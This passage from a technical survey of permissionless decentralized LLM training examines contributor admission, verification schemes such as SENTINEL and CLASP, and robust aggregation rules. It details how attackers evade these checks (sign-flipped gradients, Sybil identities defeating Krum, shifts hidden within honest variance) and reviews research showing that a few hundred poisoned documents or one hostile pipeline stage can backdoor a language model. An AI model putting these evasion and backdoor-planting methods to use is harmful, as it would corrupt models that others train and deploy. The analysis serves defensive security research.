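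A validator with a full copy of the model could still swap in one contributor's four layers and measure the loss. But this would check only the contributor's weights. The contributor could keep good weights and still return false activations to the others.

### The Pluralis-8B run

Pluralis trained the model on its Agora system from 14 May to 23 June 2026, using 500 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. Avraham and colleagues count 330 contributor machines from 176 operators. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, counting those that returned, and about 60 took part at once. Just over half had RTX 4090 or 5090 gaming cards.

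The final training loss was 2.41. Loss stayed slightly above that of a reference run on a single cluster, though the reference run covered only 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. Both runs used the same compression between stages, so the comparison shows the effect of unreliable machines but not the effect of compression.

The system processed about 170,000 tokens per second, or 4.2 tokens for every trillion operations its processors could theoretically perform. That efficiency was 63 percent of what was achieved when training Llama 3.1 8B on H100 processors in one cluster. Much of the hardware belonged to Pluralis, which ran eight machines in the first stage, sixteen in the last and four in each of the five middle stages. If Pluralis's machines all had the same type of card, they supplied about 56 percent of the theoretical computing power during the run's steadiest period. The run is therefore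 better evidence that outside contributors can add to a company's computers than that they can replace them.

### How a machine got in

A single service run by Pluralis, the Authorizer, decided which machines could join.

1. **Request.** The owner ran Agora's client software, which identified the owner's account and asked to join. Pluralis could later bar one machine or the whole account.
2. **Hardware and network.** The machine needed at least 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory and a download speed of 200 megabits per second. Its network delay could not exceed 80 milliseconds. Pluralis accepted only consumer and workstation cards and the L40S, a data-centre card. It chose the network limits after tests in which slower connections often failed to finish exchanging weights.
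3. **Software.** The service checked that the client was an official, unmodified version.
4. **Reachability.** The service could also check that other machines were able to connect to this one.
5. **Queue and stage.** The service admitted newcomers gradually, because each arrival disturbed the shared directory through which machines found one another. It also chose the machine's stage, to keep any stage from running short. While waiting, the machine downloaded a saved copy of the weights.
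6. **Credential.** The service signed a short-lived credential containing the machine's identity, its public key and an expiry time. When two machines connected, each checked the signature on the other's credential and made the other prove that it held the matching private key. A copied credential was useless without that key, and the machines did not have to consult the Authorizer each time.
7. **Catching up.** A machine with out-of-date weights spent 400 steps receiving averaged weights without affecting them. It then processed real text for 100 steps, still without affecting the average. At about 50 seconds per step, this took nearly seven hours.
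8. **Renewal or removal.** The machine had to renew its credential regularly, and Pluralis could remove it by refusing. Avraham and colleagues do not say how long a credential lasted, so it is unclear how long a barred machine could have stayed.

The service received 3.3 million requests to join from 612 internet addresses and admitted machines from 208 of them. Of the refusals, 89 percent happened because the run was already full. Modified or outdated clients, unreachable machines and invalid access tokens together accounted for less than 0.5 percent. That small share could mean that few people altered the software or that the check missed most of those who did.

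### The work Pluralis kept

Contributors could join only the five middle stages. Pluralis ran the first stage, which takes in the text, and the last, which computes the loss. Avraham and colleagues say these two stages needed stable, fast machines, but the arrangement also prevented contributors from misreporting the loss. Pluralis apparently also ran the coordinating programs, which Agora calls trainers, so its machines covered all seven stages. This matters for the claim that no party holds the whole model.

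Pluralis also kept control of the averaging. Every 20 steps, the machines in a stage averaged 5 percent of their weights, so they averaged all of them once every 400 steps. Contributors sent their values to Pluralis's machines, which returned the average. If a contributor had done the averaging and left halfway through, the weights assigned to it would have stayed unaveraged. Contributors also couldn't alter each other's numbers in transit, as a machine in INTELLECT-1's ring could have done.

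It did not prevent a contributor from sending bad weights of its own. Machines that had processed more passages had more influence on the average, and in the published algorithm each machine reported its own count. With 16 equally fast machines in a stage, each would process about 2,560 passages between averages. If one claimed a million, its weights would make up about 96 percent of the average. Avraham and colleagues describe no limit on the claimed count, although the trainers' records could have been used to check it.

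### Whether "permissionless" fits

The word "permissionless" fits if it means that anyone who meets published technical conditions may join without individual approval. The Authorizer applied its conditions automatically, and Pluralis says it did not personally know many of the 176 operators.

The run was not permissionless if the word means that nobody has the power to refuse a contributor. Pluralis wrote the conditions and could change them during the run, and its service signed every credential. It also excluded most data-centre cards to show that Agora did not need them, a reason unrelated to safety. Avraham and colleagues themselves write that the run "was not decentralized" and required Pluralis machines.

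Pluralis-8B was permissionless in the usual sense, which concerns how people join, but its openness was a policy that Pluralis could have withdrawn at any time. On Bittensor, the blockchain registers anyone who pays the fee, and no company has to issue a credential.

### What the software check proves

Avraham and colleagues do not explain how the Authorizer recognised an unmodified client. A common method is for the program to compute a fingerprint of its own files and send it to the server. This works well against accidental changes and old versions, but does little to stop an owner who wants to cheat, because the owner controls everything the machine sends. The owner could send the fingerprint of an untouched copy while running an altered version, or pass the check honestly and replace the program afterwards, because the credential identifies a key and not the software using it. Hardware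 attestation is meant to close this gap by having the processor sign a statement about its software.

Pluralis knew about the limitation. Avraham and colleagues write that the operator had no privileged channel to confirm that an admitted machine was "doing the work it was admitted to do". A monitoring program could detect machines that had joined without authorisation or were serving the wrong stage, and it accepted loss reports only from trainers. But it relied on contributors' own machines for figures such as processor use. Machines were also supposed to shut themselves down if they missed two out of three averaging rounds, but an altered client could ignore this rule.

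Avraham and colleagues tested how training responds to failures by disconnecting machines partway through averaging and, in runs with a model of about one billion parameters, making some contributors fail in every round. Training slowed noticeably when fewer than about 85 percent of the expected machines completed the averaging, and recovered once the faulty ones were gone. None of the reported tests included a machine that returned false activations or gradients on time and in the right format.

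### Watching the traffic between stages

Pluralis researchers had already tested a defence against this. Seven of the eight people who wrote the SENTINEL paper also worked on Agora. SENTINEL puts a trusted verifier between stages, and a trainer could do this job because all the traffic already passes through it. The verifier does not repeat any training. It keeps a running average of what machines in a stage normally return:

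$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\bar{h}_t$$

Here $\bar{h}_t$ is the average of the activations from the stage's machines at step $t$, and $\beta$ is 0.9, so the running average changes slowly. The verifier keeps a similar average for gradients, with $\beta$ equal to 0.8. It then uses four measures of how far each new submission is from the running average, including the average size of the difference and the share of entries with the opposite sign.

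To decide how far is too far, the verifier looks at recent distances that it accepted as normal. If $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ are the values below which a quarter, half and three quarters of those distances fall, it flags a new distance $\Gamma$ when

$$|\Gamma - q_2| \ge k\,(q_3 - q_1)$$

The factor $k$ starts at 1.5, and the software adjusts it to keep false alarms rare. If the three values are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, the verifier flags anything at or below 0.7 or at or above 1.3. A machine is banned after five violations, or immediately after an extreme one. When the verifier flags a machine, it warns the verifiers at later stages not to blame the machines there for the damage, and it replaces the affected gradients with the stored average.

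In the main experiments, Dolatabadi and colleagues trained a model of 0.6 billion parameters for 5,000 steps on 128 machines, in 16 stages of eight. A quarter of each stage's machines were attackers, though only a quarter of the attackers were active at once. Without an attack, the loss on held-out text was 3.82.

| Attack | Loss without SENTINEL | Loss with SENTINEL | Attackers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
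| Activations: all zeros | 11.76 | 3.81 | 100% |
| Activations: results from 100 steps earlier | 7.68 | 3.84 | 100% |
| Activations: added noise | 3.89 | 3.83 | 92% |
| Gradients: random numbers | 9.60 | 3.82 | 100% |
| Gradients: all signs reversed | 3.89 | 3.89 | 0% |
| Gradients: 1% of signs flipped at random | 3.98 | 3.99 | 0% |

SENTINEL reliably caught the attacks that would have ruined the model, but it missed every attacker who reversed or randomly flipped the signs of gradients. This is probably because gradients vary around zero, so their running average is close to zero, and a reversed gradient is about as far from it as an honest one.

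Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that undetected attacks have a negligible effect. They prove that, under certain assumptions, such attacks can change the final model only by an amount proportional to the detection threshold, but they don't show that this amount is negligible. A loss of 3.99 instead of 3.82 means a perplexity about 19 percent higher, which a developer would notice.

Results were mixed in larger tests. With a 4-billion-parameter model and 176 machines, SENTINEL caught 69 percent of attackers, and the loss was 3.71 instead of 3.67. In a test with a 1.2-billion-parameter model where attackers returned old activations, it caught all of them, but more than 60 percent of the machines it flagged were honest. It did catch attackers who tracked the running average and tried to drift away from it slowly.

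The list of attacks also omits an obvious way to skip the work, which is to return the input unchanged. Each layer of these models adds a correction to the numbers it receives, so the unchanged input has the right format and may be close to the right answer.

SENTINEL requires the verifiers and the machines in the first and last stages to be honest, and every participant to be honest during a warm-up period. An open run cannot assume any of this. Pluralis-8B met these conditions reasonably well, since Pluralis ran the first and last stages itself and admitted only its own machines for the first 5,000 steps.

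Fewer than half the machines in each stage may be dishonest. If the organiser assigns machines to stages at random, Dolatabadi and colleagues show that this holds with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ when the number of dishonest machines $b$ satisfies

$$b \le p\left(\frac{d}{2} - \sqrt{\frac{d}{2}\ln\frac{p}{\epsilon}}\right)$$

where $p$ is the number of stages and $d$ the number of machines in each. For five stages of 16 machines, and a 1 percent chance of failure, the formula allows only four dishonest machines out of 80. It is a cautious bound and the real limit is probably higher, but small stages are clearly easier to capture than large ones. One person with many accounts could hold several places in a stage.

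Avraham and colleagues do not mention using SENTINEL in Pluralis-8B.

Pluralis could instead have checked work by repeating it. Dolatabadi and colleagues reject full duplication because it halves training speed, from 12,966 to 6,483 tokens per second in their comparison. They also reject random spot checks because some attacks can damage the model within a few steps. Spot checks could still discourage idle participants who want to keep their place.

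### IOTA: checking a miner by repeating its layers

IOTA, the 2025 design for Bittensor's Subnet 9, relies on spot checks and gives outside miners more of the work than Agora does. A central orchestrator assigns the layers, but miners hold all of them, including the first, which receives the text, and the last, which computes the loss.

Splitting the model makes it easier to repeat a miner's work. Quinque and colleagues have the validator copy a miner's weights and optimiser state when the miners synchronise, then process the same activations as the miner and compare the results. The validator needs only enough memory for that miner's layers, and the activations are already in shared storage. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which measures direction and ignores size, so on its own it would pass a miner who multiplied every activation by ten.

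Miners also average their own weights, which Pluralis did not allow. To make this safe, IOTA splits a layer's weights into one piece for each pair of miners. Both miners in a pair average their piece, and the system compares the results. With 50 miners there are 1,225 pieces, and each miner shares one piece with each of the other 49. A miner who cheats on every piece will disagree with all its honest partners, while they agree with one another. If ten of the 50 miners fail, the system loses only the 45 pieces for which both partners failed, or 3.7 percent. This checks only the averaging, so a third miner's bad weights would pass if both partners averaged them correctly.

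### CLASP: tracing a high loss to one miner

Quinque and colleagues also propose a way to assign blame for a high loss, called CLASP (Contribution Loss Assessment via Sampling of Pathways). The orchestrator sends each piece of text along a random path, with one miner per layer, and records the path and the resulting loss. Each miner's score is the average loss of the text that passed through it:

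$$A_m = \frac{L_1 + L_2 + \dots + L_n}{n}$$

Here $A_m$ is the score of miner $m$, $n$ is the number of passages it handled, and $L_1$ to $L_n$ are the losses on those passages. A single high loss could be the fault of any miner on the path, but a bad miner is on the path every time it causes one, while its neighbours usually appear on other paths too.

Suppose a model is split into five layers with five miners each, and one miner in the third layer raises the loss from 4.50 to 4.95 whenever it takes part. Its average loss is 4.95. Miners in other layers share a path with it one time in five, so their averages are about 4.59. The other four miners in the third layer never share a path with it, so their averages stay at 4.50. Honest miners in the cheat's layer therefore have unusually low average losses, which makes the cheat easier to spot.

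Quinque and colleagues report only one test, a simulation of this kind with no language model. They drew losses at random around 4.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and assumed that a malicious miner raised both numbers by 10 percent. The malicious miners stood out clearly, but the simulation assumes the effect that a real test would have to measure. Quinque and colleagues call 10 percent conservative, which may be right for a saboteur, but a miner who cuts corners could have a much smaller effect.

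Detecting a cheat takes far more samples when the effect is small. It takes about three samples for a 10 percent effect, and about 28,000 for a 0.1 percent effect, before the gap between the cheat and miners in other layers is three times the random variation in the cheat's average. A large run could collect 28,000 samples, but the cheat would earn money in the meantime, and ordinary differences between miners might be as large as the effect.

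CLASP also assumes that the reported losses are true, although the miners in the last layer compute them. Quinque and colleagues suggest that these miners could send a compressed version of their predictions so that validators could recalculate the loss. The method also assumes that miners in different layers do not cooperate. Quinque and colleagues argue that a miner sees only the activations of neighbouring layers and so cannot easily coordinate with others. However, one owner with machines in several layers could share information between them directly. The first release of IOTA did not include CLASP, which Quinque and colleagues described as active research.

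The published formula also does little to check the backward pass. The last layer computes a sample's loss before any gradients travel back, so a miner who returns correct activations but false gradients gets a normal loss on that sample. The false gradients damage the weights of miners in earlier layers, who then produce worse activations and may be flagged by CLASP.

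## Poisoned updates that pass the checks

CLASP and Gauntlet both look for contributors whose work raises the loss or fails to lower it. They are suited to catching crude attempts to ruin the model. Targeted poisoning is harder to catch because the attacker changes the model's behavior only in a few chosen situations, leaving its ordinary predictions alone.

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) argue in *A Little Is Enough* that a ruined model is of little use to an attacker, because the operator will notice the damage and can block groups of participants until training recovers. A backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, stays in the finished model for the attacker to use later.

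### One bad update in a plain average

A single participant can make a plain average come out at any value, as Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*. If $n$ participants send updates $V_1, \dots, V_n$, and the last one knows what the others sent and wants the average to be $U$, it sends

$$V_n = nU - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} V_i$$

Suppose nine honest contributors each send 0.02 for some parameter and the tenth wants the average to be −5. It sends −50.18, and the ten values average exactly −5. An attacker who can't see the other updates can't control the result this precisely, but can still dominate the average by sending huge values, as someone did to Templar on Christmas Day.

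### Limiting the length of each update

The simplest defence is to give every update the same length, as Covenant-72B did using the median length $m$ of the submitted updates:

$$\tilde{\Delta}_r = \Delta_r \cdot \frac{m}{\|\Delta_r\|}$$

Clipping is a milder version that shortens long updates and leaves short ones alone, by replacing $m/\|\Delta_r\|$ with $\min(1, m/\|\Delta_r\|)$.

Lidin and colleagues chose scaling for Templar-1B because many of the more sophisticated methods add overhead or slow training. They write that it greatly reduced the effect of bad contributors and did no harm in simulations where everyone cooperated.

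Scaling does not depend on a particular share of honest participants, but a hostile minority has more influence than its numbers suggest. Honest updates contain a lot of noise, which partly cancels when they are added, whereas one person's identities can all push in the same direction. Suppose every update has length 1 and any two honest updates have a cosine similarity of 0.1. Twelve honest updates then add up to a vector of length

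$$\sqrt{12 + 12 \times 11 \times 0.1} \approx 5.0$$

Five identical hostile updates add up to length 5, the same as the twelve honest ones, so they push the model just as hard. If the honest updates were more alike, with a similarity of 0.5, the twelve would add up to length 8.8.

Updates of the same length can also have very different individual entries. An update with a million entries of 0.001 has length 1, and so does an update with a single entry of 1 and zeros everywhere else.

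### Taking the middle instead of the average

Other defences replace the average with something closer to a median. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analyse two. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each parameter separately. The trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest values for each parameter and averages the rest:

$$g_k = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)\,n}\sum_{x \in U_k} x$$

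Here $n$ is the number of updates, $\beta$ is the fraction dropped at each end, and $U_k$ is the set of values left for parameter $k$. If five contributors send 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 9, the average is 1.8, the median is 0.02, and the trimmed mean with one value dropped at each end is 0.023.

Blanchard and colleagues proposed a rule called Krum, which selects one whole update. Each update gets a score

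$$s(i) = \sum_{i \to j} \|V_i - V_j\|^2$$

where the sum covers the $n-f-2$ updates closest to $V_i$, and $f$ is the number of hostile participants the rule should withstand. The server uses the update with the lowest score, which is the one with the nearest neighbours.

The median works only if fewer than half the participants are hostile. The trimmed mean requires the hostile share to be at most $\beta$, which must also be below half. Krum requires $2f + 2 < n$, and its proof also assumes that honest updates differ little from one another relative to the length of the true gradient.

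One person with several identities can defeat Krum without exceeding the number of hostile updates it is designed to tolerate. With 17 updates, Krum can tolerate seven hostile ones, and each update's score is the sum of its squared distances to its eight nearest neighbors. Under the assumptions above (length 1, similarity 0.1), two honest updates are a squared distance of 1.8 apart, so an honest update scores about 14.4. If one person submits the same update under seven names, each copy is at distance zero from the six others, so only two of its eight distances add to its score. Two updates of length 1 are at most a squared distance of 4 apart, so each copy scores at most 8 and Krum selects one, whatever it contains. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that honest updates vary far less than these do.

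The median also works poorly in a run like Covenant-72B, where each contributor sent only 64 of every 4,096 entries. With 17 contributors, the median for a parameter would be zero unless at least nine sent a value for it. Taking the median of only the values received would not help much. If contributors chose their entries independently, 88 percent of the updated parameters would have a value from just one contributor. Honest contributors probably overlap more than that, but a single contributor would still decide the update for many parameters.

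Rules of this kind can also fail when nobody is hostile. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) trained a model to recognise handwritten digits from a set in which each digit was half as common as the one before. With the median or Krum, the model learned only the two most common digits and reached 75 percent accuracy, because the rules treated updates from the rarer digits as outliers. Karimireddy and colleagues warn that language data is often uneven in this way, so a median might also discard much of what a model could learn about rare words or languages.

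### Clipping around past updates

A rule that looks at each round separately cannot detect someone who pushes slightly in the same direction every time. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that with any such rule, some error remains however long training continues. Their alternative, centred clipping, starts from the previous round's result $v$ and limits how far each new update $x_i$ can pull away from it:

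$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - v)\,\min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\|x_i - v\|}\right)$$

An update within distance $\tau$ of $v$ counts in full, and one farther away counts as if it were at distance $\tau$. No single participant can move the result by more than $\tau/n$ in a round.

Participants also send a running average of their gradients, called worker momentum, instead of the latest gradient:

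$$m_{t,i} = (1-\beta)\,g_{t,i} + \beta\, m_{t-1,i}$$

Noise in honest workers' updates differs from step to step and mostly averages out, while an attacker's steady push does not, so the push becomes easier to see. In image classification tests with 25 workers, this combination came close to the accuracy of training without attackers, even with five hostile workers, or eleven in one of the attacks.

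The proof covers at most 10 percent hostile participants and assumes they are the same ones throughout. If the hostile group could change every round, no method would be guaranteed to reach the best solution. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance, "perhaps using some identification". A permissionless run by definition doesn't do this, so someone whose identity has built up a bad history can register a new one.

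The table applies these limits to a round with 17 updates, the average in Covenant-72B. It includes Bulyan, which uses Krum repeatedly to choose a group of updates and then takes their trimmed mean.

| Rule | Hostile share it is designed for | Most hostile updates allowed out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling to equal length | No fixed limit, but influence grows with the share | – |
| Median or trimmed mean | Below half | 8 |
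| Krum | $2f+2<n$ | 7 |
| Bulyan | $4f+3\le n$ | 3 |
| Centred clipping | 10 percent (in the proof) | 1 |

These limits all count identities, so one person with nine identities in the round would exceed all of them, and two would be enough to exceed the last. Registration fees make extra identities more expensive, but the organiser still can't tell how close the run is to a limit.

### Attacks that stay inside the honest spread

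Honest contributors' updates differ from each other, and an attacker can hide within those differences. Baruch and colleagues worked out how far a group of attackers can shift each parameter without standing out.

Suppose 24 of 50 workers are hostile. They need two more workers on their side of the median to form a majority. If honest values follow a bell curve, about two should lie more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean by chance. If the hostile workers all report the mean plus 1.75 standard deviations, their value is likely to be the median. They do not need to see anyone else's updates, because they can estimate the mean and standard deviation from their own honest computations.

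Baruch and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Their network had about a million parameters and reached 59.6 percent accuracy without an attack. In the first test, 20 percent of workers shifted every parameter by one standard deviation to spoil the model. In the second, 12 of 51 workers used smaller shifts to plant a backdoor, so that the model would assign any image with a bright square in the corner to a class the attackers had chosen.

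| Rule | Accuracy lost to sabotage | Accuracy on ordinary images with a backdoor | Triggered images put in the attackers' class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | 59.1% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 55.6% | 80.7% |
| Krum | 66% | 52.5% | 95.1% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 51.9% | 84.3% |

The losses in the second column appear to be relative to the original accuracy. Plain averaging did best in both tests because it dilutes the shift. If a quarter of the workers shift a value by one standard deviation, the average moves by only a quarter of a standard deviation, whereas the other rules can select the shifted value. But averaging does not reliably prevent backdoors. In a stronger version of the attack on handwritten digits, the averaged model kept 95.6 percent accuracy on ordinary images while the backdoor worked every time.

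This is some evidence for Covenant-72B's simple method. Scaling keeps a huge update from ruining the average, and averaging dilutes small shifts better than the more elaborate rules do. But the experiments used small image models, and the attackers did not have to pass a loss test. Such a test might not stop them, because their updates contain an estimate of the honest average and differ from it by no more than honest updates do.

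Tests on language models are smaller than the open runs. In *Byzantine-Robust Muon*, Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik (2026) combined worker momentum and robust aggregation with Muon, a newer optimiser. They trained a 38-million-parameter model on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and simulated four attacks with five random seeds each. Muon reached a lower perplexity under attack than two simpler optimisers. The model was about 1,900 times smaller than Covenant-72B, and in the method they analyse, workers combine their results after every step, not after 30 local steps as in Covenant-72B. The guarantees also hold only if fewer than half the participants are hostile.

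### Why a loss test misses a backdoor

Gauntlet measures whether an update lowers the loss on random web text. Suppose a hostile update teaches the model to write gibberish after a certain phrase. The phrase occurs once in a billion tokens of web text, and each time it does, the loss on the next 500 tokens is higher by 10. The average loss then rises by

$$10^{-9} \times 500 \times 10 = 0.000005$$

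If an honest update lowers the loss by 0.003, the backdoor's effect is 600 times smaller, well below the ordinary variation between rounds. Most tests would not show the effect at all, because a validator that checks each update on 400,000 tokens would come across the phrase about once in 2,500 tests. An attacker can also choose a string of characters that never occurs in ordinary text, so testing on random web text would never reveal the backdoor.

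The rest of the update can come from honest training, and Gauntlet's assigned-data test cannot show what else the contributor trained on. Learning the poison would lower the contributor's score only as much as it interfered with ordinary learning, which might be very little.

The loss test does require an attacker to supply useful training, and therefore real hardware, to stay among the selected contributors.

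### How few poisoned documents are enough

Researchers long assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training text to poison a model. At 0.1 percent, an attacker would need 260 million poisoned tokens for a model trained on 260 billion, and few attackers could place that many on the web unnoticed.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that the number of poisoned documents matters instead. The team pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed in at random. Each poisoned document contained a normal passage, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. They trained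 72 models in total, using three random seeds per setting and including some runs on more or less text.

A backdoor counted as working if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

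The same pattern appeared in two other experiments. In one, Souly and colleagues continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after the trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that included the trigger, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. The models still behaved normally without the trigger.

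### From documents to updates

Contributing updates to an open run gives an attacker some advantages over planting documents on the web. The organiser never sees the text behind an update, so filtering the training data does not help. The amount of text is no obstacle either, because 420,000 tokens is under 4 percent of what one Covenant-72B contributor processed in a single round. A contributor can also control more than the text. *FedGraph* (2026), on fine-tuning by many separate participants, lists choices an attacker can make in that setting, including the triggers, the share of poisoned examples, the training method and which updates to send.

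Hidden behaviour can also spread through shared weights to participants who have never seen a poisoned example. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) studied organisations that fine-tune a model together by exchanging adapters, which are small sets of additional weights. One participant poisoned its adapter to make the model refuse any prompt containing a trigger. The backdoor then worked in its neighbours' models 48 to 63 percent of the time.

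An attacker may be able to plant a backdoor without choosing any training text. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker who controlled one middle pipeline stage while a model went through further training. The attacker had neither the whole model nor the dataset, much like an outside contributor to Pluralis-8B. After the attack, adding a trigger word to prompts cut the share of responses that met the researchers' standard for aligned behaviour from 80 to 6 percent.

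Both attacks took place after pretraining, when a model already has abilities that an attacker can redirect. They show that this kind of attack is possible, but not that it would work in an open pretraining run.

The figure of 250 documents does not carry over directly. Several differences could make an attack through updates harder, or in some cases easier:

- **Timing.** Souly and colleagues mostly spread the poison through the whole of training. When they packed many poisoned examples into each batch, the attack needed more of them, possibly because the model has to take a certain number of successive steps on poisoned text. A contributor who took part in only a few rounds might therefore need far more than 250 documents.
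- **Averaging.** Other contributors' updates dilute a hostile one, but ordinary training dilutes a poisoned document too. With 17 contributors and 192 passages each per step, one poisoned passage has about the same weight as it would in an ordinary batch of 3,264.
- **Compression.** The small changes behind a backdoor might not be among the few entries that a contributor sends, although the error-feedback buffer would send some of them later.
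- **Size and behaviour.** The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters, and the backdoors produced simple effects such as gibberish. A backdoor that makes a model act subtly against its user may need more examples.

The broader finding, that the amount of poisoned text needed to backdoor a model depends little on how much clean text it sees, probably does carry over. If so, adding many honest contributors to an open run protects it less than their share of the work would suggest. A reliable estimate would require training a model with local steps and compressed updates, with a known attacker among the contributors, and measuring how often the backdoor survives.

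### Possible defences and their limits

#### Rotating the data

Gauntlet already changes both the assigned text and the scoring text every round. But a contributor can still add other text, and new random web text is no more likely than the old to contain the trigger. Validators could test for suspicious phrases, but they would have to guess which ones.

#### Screening updates

Biswas and colleagues designed CHORUS, a filter that lets each participant reject backdoored adapters before combining them with its own. CHORUS needs no knowledge of the trigger, and it reduced the backdoor's success rate among the attacker's neighbours to at most 2.2 percent. The result is promising, but it concerns fine-tuning, where a participant starts with a working model. In pretraining, the whole model is changing, and Top-k compression leaves only a small part of each contributor's change to examine.

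Checking a record of training instead of the update can also miss backdoors. *PoTS* (2025), which proposes auditing individual training steps for backdoors, reports that an earlier method based on weight changes and loss patterns could detect unauthorised data but not backdoor attacks.

#### Auditing the finished model

Normal benchmarks will not reveal a backdoor in a finished model, and searching for the trigger by brute force quickly becomes impractical as the trigger gets longer. Covenant-72B's vocabulary has 262,208 tokens, which makes about 69 billion possible two-token phrases. At a thousand phrases a second, testing them all would take more than two years, and testing every three-token phrase would take over half a million years. Better search methods may be much faster, and Souly and colleagues list them among the defences that need more research.

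If someone finds a trigger and the open run has kept its updates, auditors could apply each saved update to the model from its round and see which ones strengthened the hidden behaviour. The Covenant-72B run selected roughly 105,000 updates of about 2 gigabytes each, so storing them all would take a manageable 210 terabytes or so. The audit would identify the accounts responsible, though not necessarily the people behind them.

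#### Clean training afterwards

An organiser can try to weaken a backdoor by training the model further on its own machines with trusted text. In the language-switching experiment, Souly and colleagues continued training on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps, and the backdoor slowly weakened. The rate depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they found no clear pattern.

Covenant-72B's annealing phase apparently still ran on the open network, so a hostile contributor could have kept taking part. The developers did the later fine-tuning themselves, but nobody has shown that fine-tuning of that length removes a backdoor from a model of this size.

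Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survived realistic safety training, and they call the earlier evidence inconclusive. Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that backdoors that trigger gibberish output survived fine-tuning in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, but did not plant them during pretraining. In Ersoy and colleagues' experiment, the attack still succeeded in 60 percent of cases after safety training.

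## Proof-of-learning: evidence that the training was done

The defences described so far examine an update after a contributor has made it. A contributor could also keep a record of the training behind the update, so that someone else can repeat parts of the work and compare results. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed such a scheme for two uses. A company could show that it trained a model rather than stole it, and an organiser who gives training work to strangers could check what they return. Most of the paper's security analysis concerns a thief who already has the finished weights and wants to fake a training record with little computation.

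### The record and the check

Jia and colleagues call the party that trains the prover and the party that checks the verifier. During training, the prover saves:

- the model's weights every $k$ steps (a checkpoint),
- the indices of the examples in each step's batch,
- a hash of those examples, which prevents the prover from substituting other data later,
- the learning rate and other settings for each step.

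The prover encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it, then signs and timestamps it. This stops someone else from copying the record and claiming to have made it first. The verifier then checks the record in four steps.

1. It examines the starting weights. If the prover claims a random start, a statistical test compares each layer with the distribution that should have produced it. If training started from an existing model, that model needs its own proof.
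2. It measures the distance between each checkpoint and the next, and picks the $Q$ largest changes in each epoch (one pass through the data).
3. For each of these, it loads the earlier checkpoint $W_t$ and repeats the $k$ steps with the recorded data and settings, which gives its own result $W'_{t+k}$.
4. It accepts the interval if

$$d(W'_{t+k},\, W_{t+k}) \le \delta$$

Here $d$ is a distance measure, such as Euclidean distance, and $\delta$ is the tolerance. A single failure is enough to reject the proof.

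If an epoch has $S$ steps, the prover saves $S/k$ checkpoints per epoch and the verifier repeats a fraction $Qk/S$ of the training. The product of these two numbers is $Q$, so for a given $Q$, reducing the verifier's work requires more storage. Jia and colleagues point out that saving once per epoch, as many developers do anyway, adds no storage. But each epoch then has only one interval, so checking it in every epoch repeats all of the training. With ten checkpoints per epoch and $Q = 1$, the verifier repeats a tenth of the training.

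### Why the check needs a tolerance

Different processors round differently, so even an honest repeat of a training step does not exactly match the original, and the gap grows with each step.

Jia and colleagues measured how closely a training run can be reproduced, using ResNet-20, a small image classifier that they trained on CIFAR-10 for 78,000 steps. They expressed the error as a fraction of the distance between two independently trained models. When they repeated one step at a time, the largest error was about 0.001. When they repeated the whole run from the same starting weights, with the same batches in the same order, the error was 0.955, so the copy was almost as far from the original as an independently trained model. Restricting the software to deterministic operations cut the error to 0.569, but it slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. A verifier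 therefore has to check short intervals.

Jia and colleagues require a tolerance above the largest honest error and below the distance between unrelated models. For single steps of ResNet-20, that allows anything from about 0.07 to 71, which is far too wide to be much help. The tolerance also has to be well below the distance that honest training covers between two checkpoints, or a prover could save the same weights twice and pass.

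Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, use a measure that takes this into account:

$$\frac{\|\hat{W}_i - W_i\|}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|\hat{W}_i - W_{i-1}\| + \|W_i - W_{i-1}\|\right)} < \epsilon$$

The prover's checkpoints are $W_{i-1}$ and $W_i$, and $\hat{W}_i$ is the verifier's recomputed version of $W_i$. If $W_i$ and $\hat{W}_i$ are each 10 units from $W_{i-1}$ and 0.5 apart, the ratio is 0.05. If the prover left the weights unchanged, the ratio is 2, the highest possible value.

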